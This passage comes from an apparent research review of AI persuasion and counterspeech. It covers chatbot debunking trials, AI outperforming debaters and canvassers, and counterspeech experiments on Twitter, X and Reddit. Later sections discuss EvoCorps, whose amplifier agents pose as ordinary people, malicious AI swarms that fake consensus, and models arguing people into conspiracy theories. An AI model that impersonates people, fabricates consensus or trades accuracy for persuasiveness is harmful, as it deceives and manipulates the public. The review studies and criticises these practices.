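With the standard chatbot, belief fell by 10.9 points. It fell by about as much when the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them (11.6 points), presented the exchange as a debate (11.9) or had the model write half as much (13.8). Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference (belief fell by 9.1 points).

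Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the model had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument and used stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy instead. Most of the persuasive effect therefore seems to come from facts. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so politeness or apparent neutrality might still help a little.

This result is encouraging for human campaigners, because people can use facts too. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as persuasive as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. But it is hard for a person to have that evidence ready for whichever theory the next person believes.

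### Conversation or a single message

If facts account for most of the persuasion, a campaign may not need a conversation. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues gave some participants a single message that answered the reasons they had written down, with no chance to reply. Belief fell by 10.3 points more than in the control group, an estimated 79% of the effect of the full conversation (interval 58% to 101%). Of the people assigned to the single message, 0.8% dropped out, compared with 5.1% of those assigned to the conversation. A campaign could send such a message to anyone who wrote in with a question, and many people who would never argue with a chatbot might read it.

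In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailoring a message nor holding a conversation made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than a generic message. In two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, the model argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message and others read one written to suit their traits and beliefs. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers had expected the generic message to be the weakest and motivational interviewing the strongest, but all four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

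*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion so far, compared a 200-word message with a conversation about the same British political issues. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another, gains of about 3 and 3.5 points.

These results are easier to reconcile than they look. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more. Suppose their generic message moved people by 3 points and conversation improved on it by the percentages that Hackenburg and colleagues found:

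**3 × 0.41 ≈ 1.2 points; 3 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6 points**

The experiments could easily have missed a gain of that size. It is still unclear why all the effects were so small, though the models were older and the two American topics may have been more divisive than the average British one.

A generic text does much worse when people hold a particular belief for particular reasons. After the attacks on Trump and Kirk, Costello and colleagues gave some participants a list of the known facts instead of a conversation. The list lowered belief in the participant's own theory by only about 1 point more than an unrelated chat, while the conversation lowered it by about 7. A fact sheet can't answer objections its writer didn't anticipate, but this comparison doesn't separate the value of conversation from the value of tailoring. *The Promise and Limits of Conversational Agents for Misinformation Correction*,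 a review of 15 randomised experiments, concludes that chatbots reliably work better than no intervention but have mixed results compared with other kinds of correction.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also examined how a campaign could make its chatbot more persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

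Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart, although they were the same size and differed only in their later training, when the developer shapes how the model behaves.

The researchers then trained models to persuade. The best method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The method worked even on a fairly small model, so groups that can't afford the largest models, including hostile groups, could build a persuasive chatbot.

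The researchers also compared eight strategies that they instructed models to use, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, and was 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it to "be as persuasive as you can". Persuasion training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%, both by getting models to use more information.

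Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons in advance, or details such as age and party, but no method gained more than 1 point. This is compatible with the idea that conversation works by answering a person's own reasons, because people mention those reasons as they talk and models without this information could respond to them too. The result mainly counts against expecting large gains from collecting data on the people a campaign targets.

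Instructions to supply information don't make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to models from four companies. It made Anthropic's Claude slightly more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 to 13 percentage points. A campaign would have to test its own combination of model and instructions, and retest it after each model update.

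Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a short video by a human advocate for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that chatbots using older models were about as persuasive as videos.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

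*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies, some of them using models as old as GPT-3, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. This supports the view that early models had no special advantage.

Newer models do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested them against 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such participants, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their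 careers.

Everyone used text chat. The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

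Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the debaters, tournament winners or ordinary participants outperformed the AI once the researchers accounted for chance.

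The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed as the debaters, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This is a correlation, and the researchers don't know whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims raise the odds of including one that persuades the listener, or whether a long list looks impressive.

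*Just the Facts* seems at first to contradict this account, because the chatbot there lost nothing when it wrote half as much. But its claims fell only from 26 to 18 per conversation. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the debating results suggest, the 4.2 points lost between 37 claims and 12 imply a much smaller loss here:

**4.2 × ln(26/18) ÷ ln(37/12) ≈ 1.4 points**

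That experiment couldn't have detected so small a difference.

If the AI's main advantage is the quantity of information it provides, a charity might narrow the gap by giving its volunteers well-sourced paragraphs to adapt and paste. These experiments didn't test that. The typed format also favored the AI, since canvassers normally rely on speech and many people type slowly. We therefore don't know whether an AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser on the doorstep or a friend.

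### From changed minds to signatures and donations

A counter-messaging campaign often wants people to do something, such as get vaccinated, leave a group or stop sharing a rumour. In a final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI compete with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but there is little doubt that the AI increased donations more.

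In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

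The chatbots that changed people's opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing their opinion but the worst for getting them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy for signing, which let the model mix all the methods.

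These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few points. With 15 combinations, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so they don't show that a person's opinion is unrelated to what that person does.

The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it increased signing mostly among people who already had. A counter-messaging campaign shouldn't assume it would get the same effects on behaviour, because its audience is usually people who disagree, and because leaving a movement is far harder than signing a petition.

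### What remains after weeks or months

Researchers have followed up several of these trials, and the results vary a great deal.

The persuasive effect faded fastest in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o talked to Americans about transgender rights in terms of each person's own moral values, such as fairness or loyalty. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the gain had disappeared a week later.

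| Study | Subject | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 16.8 points | No significant change after 2 months |
| Crabtree and colleagues, 2026 | Transgender rights | 0.09–0.29 SD | Much smaller after 1 week |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | About 9 points | 36–42% left after 1 month |
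| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Same paper | Donation to charity | 21.3 pence | Not detectable after 4.5 months |

DebunkBot's result is the outlier. Its effect would still have been 12.7 points if everyone who missed the follow-ups had returned to their original belief. One possible explanation is that people don't easily forget learning that their main piece of evidence is false, while news and friends continue to influence their opinions about policy. This fits the results, but no trial has tested it by following both kinds of belief in the same people.

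The policy results suggest that the effect on opinions doesn't fade at a constant rate. About 14% of it remained after ten months, but if 40% had survived each month, almost nothing would have been left (0.4^10, or about 0.01%). The two studies used different models and participants, so their results can't be joined into a single curve, but they are consistent with a large early loss followed by a small lasting effect. After ten months, the human persuaders' effect had shrunk to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

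For a campaign, 1.9 points after most of a year is a respectable return on a quarter of an hour.

A lasting change in one belief doesn't necessarily protect people from the next rumour. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people didn't get better at judging claims on their own. After the Trump and Kirk experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants about later attacks. Participants who had talked with the debunking AI after the first attempt on Trump's life had about half the odds of saying, after the second attempt two months later, that only a select few would ever know the truth. But the conversation about Kirk had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later. It may have lowered conspiracy beliefs in general by 3.3 points, but the evidence is weak.

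### Paid listeners, and those who argue back

Wardle and colleagues think trials like these miss much of what happens in a conversation. They read DebunkBot's published transcripts to find out how people resisted it. Some treated the chatbot as a naive person, including one who told it that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth". Others got angry, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." An average fall in belief doesn't describe these people, who were often the most invested in their theory.

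Wardle and colleagues also object that researchers rarely measure what participants think the chatbot is. Someone who thinks it consults every database in the world will interpret the same reply differently from someone who thinks liberals programmed it. So the facts may persuade only people who already regard the source as fair. The trials provide some evidence against this, since DebunkBot still lowered belief by more than 10 points among people with fairly low trust in AI. A further objection, which the trials don't address, is that nearly all this research took place in English and in rich countries.

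Their complaint that researchers measure only short-term changes of attitude is less fair than it was when most trials ended with the survey, because some have since followed people for ten months or counted signatures and donations. A harder problem is that everyone in these experiments had agreed to do a paid survey. The policy conversations with expert persuaders and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such attention is hard to reproduce elsewhere. The ads on Facebook and Instagram showed that few people accept an invitation to such a conversation, even for a dollar.

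### Persuasive whether or not it is true

A fact-check of a sample of DebunkBot's arguments found 99% of them true, according to the Science Media Centre. Unfortunately, much the same method can also spread conspiracy theories, which suggests that the arguments don't have to be true to persuade people.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a theory and had GPT-4o argue either for or against it. With a version of the model without safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with OpenAI's safeguards, produced similar changes (11.9 up and 12.9 down). People also rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial, and trusted AI more after talking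 to it.

The truth had some advantage, since shifts of 40 points or more were twice as common among people whom the model talked out of a theory (16%) as among those it talked into one (8%). When the researchers told the misled participants what had happened and had the AI correct its false claims, their belief fell below where it had started.

False claims can also be as persuasive as true ones in ordinary political arguments. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05), so a campaign can't rely on its audience to reveal that its chatbot is making things up.

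A team building a persuasive chatbot may have an incentive not to check its accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments and concluded that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A team that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that changes the most minds could therefore end up with one that misinforms people, without anyone intending it. Measuring accuracy as well as persuasion would reveal the problem, but would sometimes mean choosing a less persuasive version.

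When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. They present this safeguard as a proof of concept, since anyone who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out. It is more useful to honest sponsors, who can include it in every prompt. But the instruction can't supply facts that the model doesn't have, and a model that relies on a false source may repeat the error fluently.

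In the days after the attempt on Trump's life, the AI had few facts to supply because almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. Costello and colleagues found that it relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It stressed how much was still unknown, asked people what would change their minds and urged them to check credible sources. This still lowered belief in people's own theories by 7 points, roughly half the usual effect. It did not increase their trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one.

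## Replying in public threads

Unlike a private conversation with a chatbot, a public reply has several audiences. Suppose someone comments under a local news story that the refugees in the town's new hostel carry diseases, and a neighbour replies with the health office's figures. The commenter may reconsider, and the refugees may feel less alone. A few hundred people who never comment may also read the reply, and many of them will use the thread to judge what the town thinks. Four objections make a thread with nine hostile comments look like an argument rather than a consensus.

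That impression can be wrong even if every account is real. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger et al., 2026) cites a survey in which only 25% of Germans who had seen hate speech online had stepped in against it. The hateful comments may therefore come from a loud minority, while most readers disagree and say nothing. This is a good argument for counterspeech, and for letting software do more of it, because volunteers have limited time and often get abuse in return.

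### Empathy, humour and warnings

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment, run on Twitter in the winter of 2020–21. The researchers randomly assigned 1,350 users who had posted something racist or xenophobic to receive one of three kinds of reply or none. An empathetic reply told them that such language hurts, for example, African Americans. A warning reminded them that their friends and family could see the tweet. A humorous reply showed a picture of an animal with a caption asking them to stop tweeting. The researchers replied within a day, from accounts that they ran by hand and that looked like ordinary users' accounts.

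Only empathy had a consistent effect. It made people 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet, or about one extra deletion for every 12 replies. Over the next four weeks, they also posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group (0.10 SD). Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a summary from a lab involved in the study, puts the reduction at around one-third, which implies that the control group posted about four each.

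The evidence for the "one-third" figure is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured six outcomes for each kind of reply, and after they corrected for testing that many, none of the effects was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A joint test across four of the outcomes did find an effect of empathy. But people who received the empathetic reply also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share of their tweets didn't change significantly, so some of them may just have stopped tweeting for a while.

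Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment a year later. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) analysed replies to 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Some replies asked the tweet's author to imagine being a member of the targeted group, some asked them to remember being attacked online themselves, some described a friend from the targeted group who had been hurt by such tweets, and others simply expressed disapproval. Users in the control group got no reply, partly because the researchers worried that even a neutral one might bring a hateful tweet more attention.

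In the control group, 5.1% of people deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who received any of the three replies about perspective. That is one extra deletion for about 28 replies. The effect was much smaller than in the first experiment but remained significant after correction. Disapproval had no significant effect, and no kind of reply significantly reduced xenophobic posting over the next four weeks.

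The more interesting result concerns onlookers. Tweets that received a perspective reply got 0.91 likes on average, compared with 1.98 in the control group. Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, but that explains little of the gap. If the deleted tweets were typical, the extra deletions would have lowered the average by only about 4%:

**1 − (0.913 ÷ 0.949) ≈ 0.04**

The actual fall was 54%, so public replies may do more to discourage approval of a post than to change its author. But after correction for multiple tests, the result just missed significance at the 5% level, and retweets did not change significantly.

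People who had posted hateful tweets rarely apologized when the researchers replied to them. Of their 418 answers, 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the hateful message or attacked the account that had replied. Gennaro and colleagues point out that they measured what people expressed in public, so they can't tell whether anyone's attitude to minorities changed. Someone who deletes a racist tweet may regret only that others saw it.

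### Who is replying

The same words may also work differently depending on who appears to write them. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) studied white men who had harassed people on Twitter with anti-Black slurs. Munger reprimanded them from accounts that appeared to belong to either a white man or a Black man and had either many followers or few, then tracked the men's behavior for two months. The abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, reports a significant reduction in slurs among men reprimanded by a seemingly white man with many followers.

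This suggests that the reprimand worked partly by showing the men what respected members of their own group would tolerate. That is awkward for AI counterspeech, because an openly labelled program doesn't belong to anyone's group, while an unlabelled one could pose as a member of whichever group works best.

### Organised groups in Germany

In Germany, researchers could study replies from organised groups. Reconquista Germanica was a highly organised far-right group that formed shortly before the 2017 federal election to help the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland. In April 2018, after journalists had exposed the group, the television host Jan Böhmermann encouraged viewers to form a counter-group. They called it Reconquista Internet and set out to answer hate with "love and reason", according to *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020).

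The two groups were useful to researchers because their members had in effect labelled themselves. *Countering hate on social media* (2020) used the members' tweets to train software to recognise hate and counterspeech, then applied it to more than 130,000 conversations. Obermaier and colleagues cite the 2020 study of the groups' impact as evidence that counterspeech can improve discussions and stop them deteriorating. Joshua Garland, who worked on that study, is also one of the report's authors.

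This evidence is weaker than an experiment because nobody randomly assigned conversations to Reconquista Internet. The group began soon after journalists exposed its opponents, and that exposure alone could have changed the tone of German Twitter. Software trained on the two groups' posts may also have learned partly to recognise their style rather than hate in general.

A later analysis, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, examined which kinds of reply preceded improvements in more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years. Plain opinions without insults, even if they contained no facts, were followed by the least hate. Sarcasm sometimes helped too, especially when organised extreme groups were present. This is encouraging for volunteers, since anyone can give a plain opinion. Plain opinions may work less well for AI agents, because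 readers have little reason to care about a program's opinion of refugees.

Hostile replies can drive people out of a group without making them less hateful. USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) reports that replies attacking the author made people about 10% more likely to leave a Reddit hate group. The researcher Keith Burghardt still advises against such replies because they make discussions more hostile and may push people towards extremist forums where nobody argues back, effects that a campaign would miss if it counted only departures.

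### AI-written replies on X

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested whether a language model could do better by tailoring each reply to the post. In June and July 2024, the researchers replied to hateful posts on X. Some users received one of several stock messages written by people, and others received a reply that Meta's Llama 3 had written for their particular post. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of posting hate. The researchers checked the AI's replies and posted them from accounts that looked like ordinary users'.

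The table shows what the 2,664 users did over the following two weeks. Toxicity is a software rating of how rude or aggressive their posts were.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Stock message, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI-written, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
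| AI-written, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The stock warning did best, and users who received it wrote about one fewer hateful post each than users in the control group. People who received the AI's appeal to empathy were less likely to delete their post than people who received nothing. Hateful posts were more common after the AI's warnings than after the stock warnings, and toxicity was higher after the AI's appeals to empathy than after the stock appeals.

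"May backfire" is a fair title if it is read as a tentative claim. Of the researchers' 18 main comparisons, four were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. None of the four survived a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and one disappeared when the researchers allowed for different effects on X's paying subscribers. The results also varied by measure. After the AI's appeals to empathy, users posted fewer hateful posts than the control group, but their posts became more toxic. The low deletion rate can't be due to AI alone, because the human-written appeals to empathy had nearly the same rate.

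Tailoring replies to the original post brought no visible benefit in the experiment, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped it would make the replies more persuasive.

This result also reverses the one from 2021, when empathy worked and warnings did not, even though Bär and colleagues modelled their stock messages on that experiment. They suggest that X had become more hostile by 2024 and that users had less to fear from misbehaving. This is possible, but I would expect such reversals anyway if the true effects of a single reply are close to zero and each experiment mostly measures noise.

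Bär and colleagues also suggest that users might have recognised the AI's writing and felt deceived. Obermaier and colleagues report this as a finding, but Bär and colleagues offered it only as a possible explanation. The experiment measured deletions, hateful posts and toxicity, which don't show what users thought of the replies.

Tailored replies look better when researchers ask people to rate them. Cima and Cresci (2024), in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, had a small Llama model adapt its replies to the discussion and the user, and raters recruited online found the best versions more persuasive than generic ones. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, also gave the model information about the community. The raters hadn't written the hateful posts, so agreeing with a reply wouldn't embarrass them. Their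 ratings may be a better guide to how onlookers would respond than to how the posters would, although rating a reply as persuasive is different from being persuaded by it.

A simpler bot had more success on Reddit. In a 2021 study by Bilewicz and colleagues, which Obermaier and colleagues describe, a bot watched two communities and answered personal attacks with disapproval, a reminder of social norms or an appeal to empathy, and the share of verbal aggression fell. A personal attack is easier to recognise and disown than a prejudice, so the bot may have had an easier task.

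### Taking the argument out of public view

If people refuse to back down because others are watching, a private conversation might work better. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested this with seven Reddit communities whose moderators had agreed to help. They contacted people whose comments moderators had removed as toxic and invited them to talk to a chatbot. About 12% responded, compared with the 0.9% who accepted a paid invitation on Facebook and Instagram, perhaps because the removal had just given the Reddit users something to talk about.

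Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people took part. Some talked to one of five versions of the chatbot, which used approaches such as storytelling, group norms or questions that encouraged reflection. The control group agreed to take part but had no conversation. People were hostile in 21% of the conversations, and 21% of participants reflected on their own behaviour. Some expressed remorse.

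Over the following month, none of the five versions of the chatbot significantly changed how toxic people's comments were, even though the transcripts had made success seem likely. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbot's best conversations may have been with people who had less need of it.

The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones are more persuasive. But their advantage seems to come mostly from supplying facts, and an insult often isn't based on a mistaken fact. Someone who calls a stranger an idiot during an argument may already agree that they shouldn't.

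### EvoCorps: calming a whole discussion

A single reply seems to have a small effect at best. *EvoCorps* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, which uses many agents to change the course of a whole discussion in a simulated social network. It is designed to intervene while the discussion is still developing, because fact-checks and removals usually come after a hostile campaign has spread.

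EvoCorps divides the work among four roles. An analyst agent watches for discussions that are becoming extreme or angry. A strategist decides how to respond. A leader drafts several messages using a library of arguments and background material, and picks the best one. Amplifiers then support that message while posing as different kinds of people, including ordinary users, experts and community figures.

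The analyst then measures how the discussion has changed, and the system gives itself a score:

**reward = −λ₁ × change in extremity + λ₂ × change in sentiment**

Extremity is how far the average comment is from a neutral position, sentiment is how positive the comments are, and the two λs set how much each counts. The underlying language models don't change, but arguments that score well get more weight in later rounds, and the strategist can look up what worked before.

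This score worries me because it doesn't include accuracy, so a false but soothing argument can score as well as a true one, although the system's library is meant to keep its arguments grounded. The score also treats calm and moderation as good in themselves. A discussion of a real police cover-up ought to be angry, but EvoCorps would count that anger as a problem.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 50 simulated users over 30 time steps. Two small language models played the users, who read a stream of real and false news. In three of the four conditions, malicious agents promoted exaggerated versions of the stories. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for the ordinary users' comments at the end of the simulation.

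| Condition | Positive sentiment | Extremity | Comments with fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 33.4 | 44.7 | 36.1 |
| Attack, no defence | 25.1 | 45.1 | 37.2 |
| Attack, with fact-checks and removals | 29.0 | 41.8 | 32.2 |
| Attack, with EvoCorps | 39.2 | 31.1 | 21.7 |

EvoCorps clearly did best on these measures. But the attack barely affected extremity, which reached 44.7 without attackers and 45.1 with them. EvoCorps lowered it to 31.1, making the simulated public more moderate than it would have been with neither an attack nor an intervention. Some people would welcome that, but it is harder to defend than undoing the effects of an attack.

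Lin and colleagues also removed each role in turn. Without the amplifiers, extremity rose to 43.2, which means that most of the improvement disappeared:

**(43.2 − 31.1) ÷ (45.1 − 31.1) = 12.1 ÷ 14.0 ≈ 86%**

Removing the strategist or the leader also eliminated most of the benefit, so the roles depend on each other and these shares can't be added together. Still, in this simulation, a well-argued message had little effect unless a crowd appeared to agree with it.

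### Why simulated users can't settle the matter

The simulated users are language models, which tend to go along with what they read. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the comparison between conditions is fair because every condition used the same models. Using the same models doesn't solve the problem if EvoCorps works because those models are compliant. A model that gives in to a polite consensus would make any system of agreeing voices look effective.

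Real people can also resent being managed. They may suspect that a helpful stranger is a bot, take screenshots and mock it, or leave. Lin and colleagues say their simulation doesn't model resistance to automated messages, and it leaves out images and memes. Language models also did part of the grading. The experiments with real people are a reason for caution, since tailored replies that impressed raters had no obvious effect on people who had posted hate.

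A further problem is that Lin and colleagues oppose using the system in the form they tested. They write in their ethics statement that agents on a real platform should be clearly identified as AI and must not impersonate people. But the amplifiers in the simulation posed as people, and the main results don't include a labelled version. Ten labelled accounts repeating one organisation's message would presumably impress readers less than ten apparent strangers who agree. So we can learn little from the results about the version its designers consider acceptable.

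### False consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fake crowd is itself a danger. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Older bot networks were often easy to detect because they repeated the same text. Agents that each write differently are harder to detect and look more like a real public.

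Their main concern is false consensus. People use the views of others as evidence, which is often sensible because a group can be right more often than its members. But this works only if the members judge independently. Suppose 11 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If one operator with the same 60% chance controls all 11 accounts, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, and a reader who trusts it will be counting one person's opinion 11 times.

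Real people may then repeat the apparent majority view and make it look even stronger. Those who disagree may keep quiet because they think they are alone. Schroeder and colleagues also worry that people who learn such swarms exist may dismiss real protests as fake, or stop trusting online conversation altogether.

These harms are mostly a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues present them as conditional. They note that a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and more adaptable, but it would still have to reach people. Some evidence suggests that individual AI comments can persuade in public threads. For example, AI accounts in a covert Reddit experiment changed minds at three to six times the human rate, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate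 Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. This evidence doesn't show how much a coordinated crowd would add.

### Does a well-meant swarm avoid the problem?

I think a campaign deceives readers if its agents pose as independent people. Even if every comment is true and polite, readers will be wrong about how many people hold that view, and fact-checking the comments can't correct that. The same problem applies to a lesser extent to the human experiments, in which researchers' accounts posed as ordinary users, though each subject received only one reply.

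The best argument for a hidden counter-swarm is that the other side may already have distorted the discussion. If 200 fake accounts claim that a town hates its refugees, 200 more on the other side might bring the thread closer to what residents think. But the operator would need to know what residents think, and when to stop. EvoCorps had no such target. Its score kept rewarding it for making people more moderate, and they ended up much more moderate than in the discussion without attackers. When a platform can find the fake accounts, removing or labelling them would correct the false impression more directly.

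Schroeder and colleagues give other reasons not to expect good swarms to cancel out bad ones. Platforms often reward outrage and group loyalty, which suits manipulators better than people urging calm. Honest campaigners also can't use impersonation and emotional exploitation without ceasing to be honest. And if both sides flood a discussion, they may drown out human voices. Obermaier and colleagues share this last concern, which they call "censorship by noise".

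Schroeder and colleagues call defensive agents perhaps the riskiest countermeasure, but they don't rule them out entirely. Such agents would need independent oversight and clear labels showing who runs them. They should post sparingly, and only where someone has verified that manipulation is taking place. US Special Operations Command has asked for a very different system.

A labelled agent that posts one sourced reply would avoid creating a false consensus, and could correct one, for example by linking to a survey of what residents think. But it would lack the amplifiers that seemed to matter so much in EvoCorps. Obermaier and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which AI supplies facts and patiently points out contradictions, while people express empathy and stand up for those under attack. This seems sensible to me, because a refugee learns something about the town from a neighbour's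 support that they can't learn from a program's. If an AI helps the neighbour write the reply, one real person is still behind it.

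## Backfire and general distrust

A video or chatbot that changes nobody's mind only wastes money, but some leave people further from the truth than before. In the earlier example, a resident who half believes the clinic rumour could react badly to the city's video in three ways. She may become surer that the rumour is true, which is backfire in the strict sense. She may think no differently about the clinic but resent the lecture and ignore the city's next message. Or she may develop general distrust, dropping the rumour but becoming so wary that she also disbelieves the clinic's genuine letter about a recalled drug.

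Evaluators need different questions to find each of these, though people often call them all "backfire". If evaluators ask only about the rumour in a survey, for instance, they will miss her resentment.

### The study that made backfire famous

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock news report. It quoted a speech by President George W. Bush that could suggest Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some copies also described an official report that had found no stockpiles. The students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the American invasion and had hidden or destroyed them in time.

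Among conservatives, 32% of those who hadn't read the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who had. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who argue hard against unwelcome information may end up with more arguments for their own side in mind than they started with.

But the study had only 33 conservatives. If about half of them read the correction, the doubling amounts to roughly five people. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment the following spring, with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. The reason is unclear, but conservatives may have had less reason to defend the claim because the Bush administration had been distancing itself from the weapons as a reason for the war.

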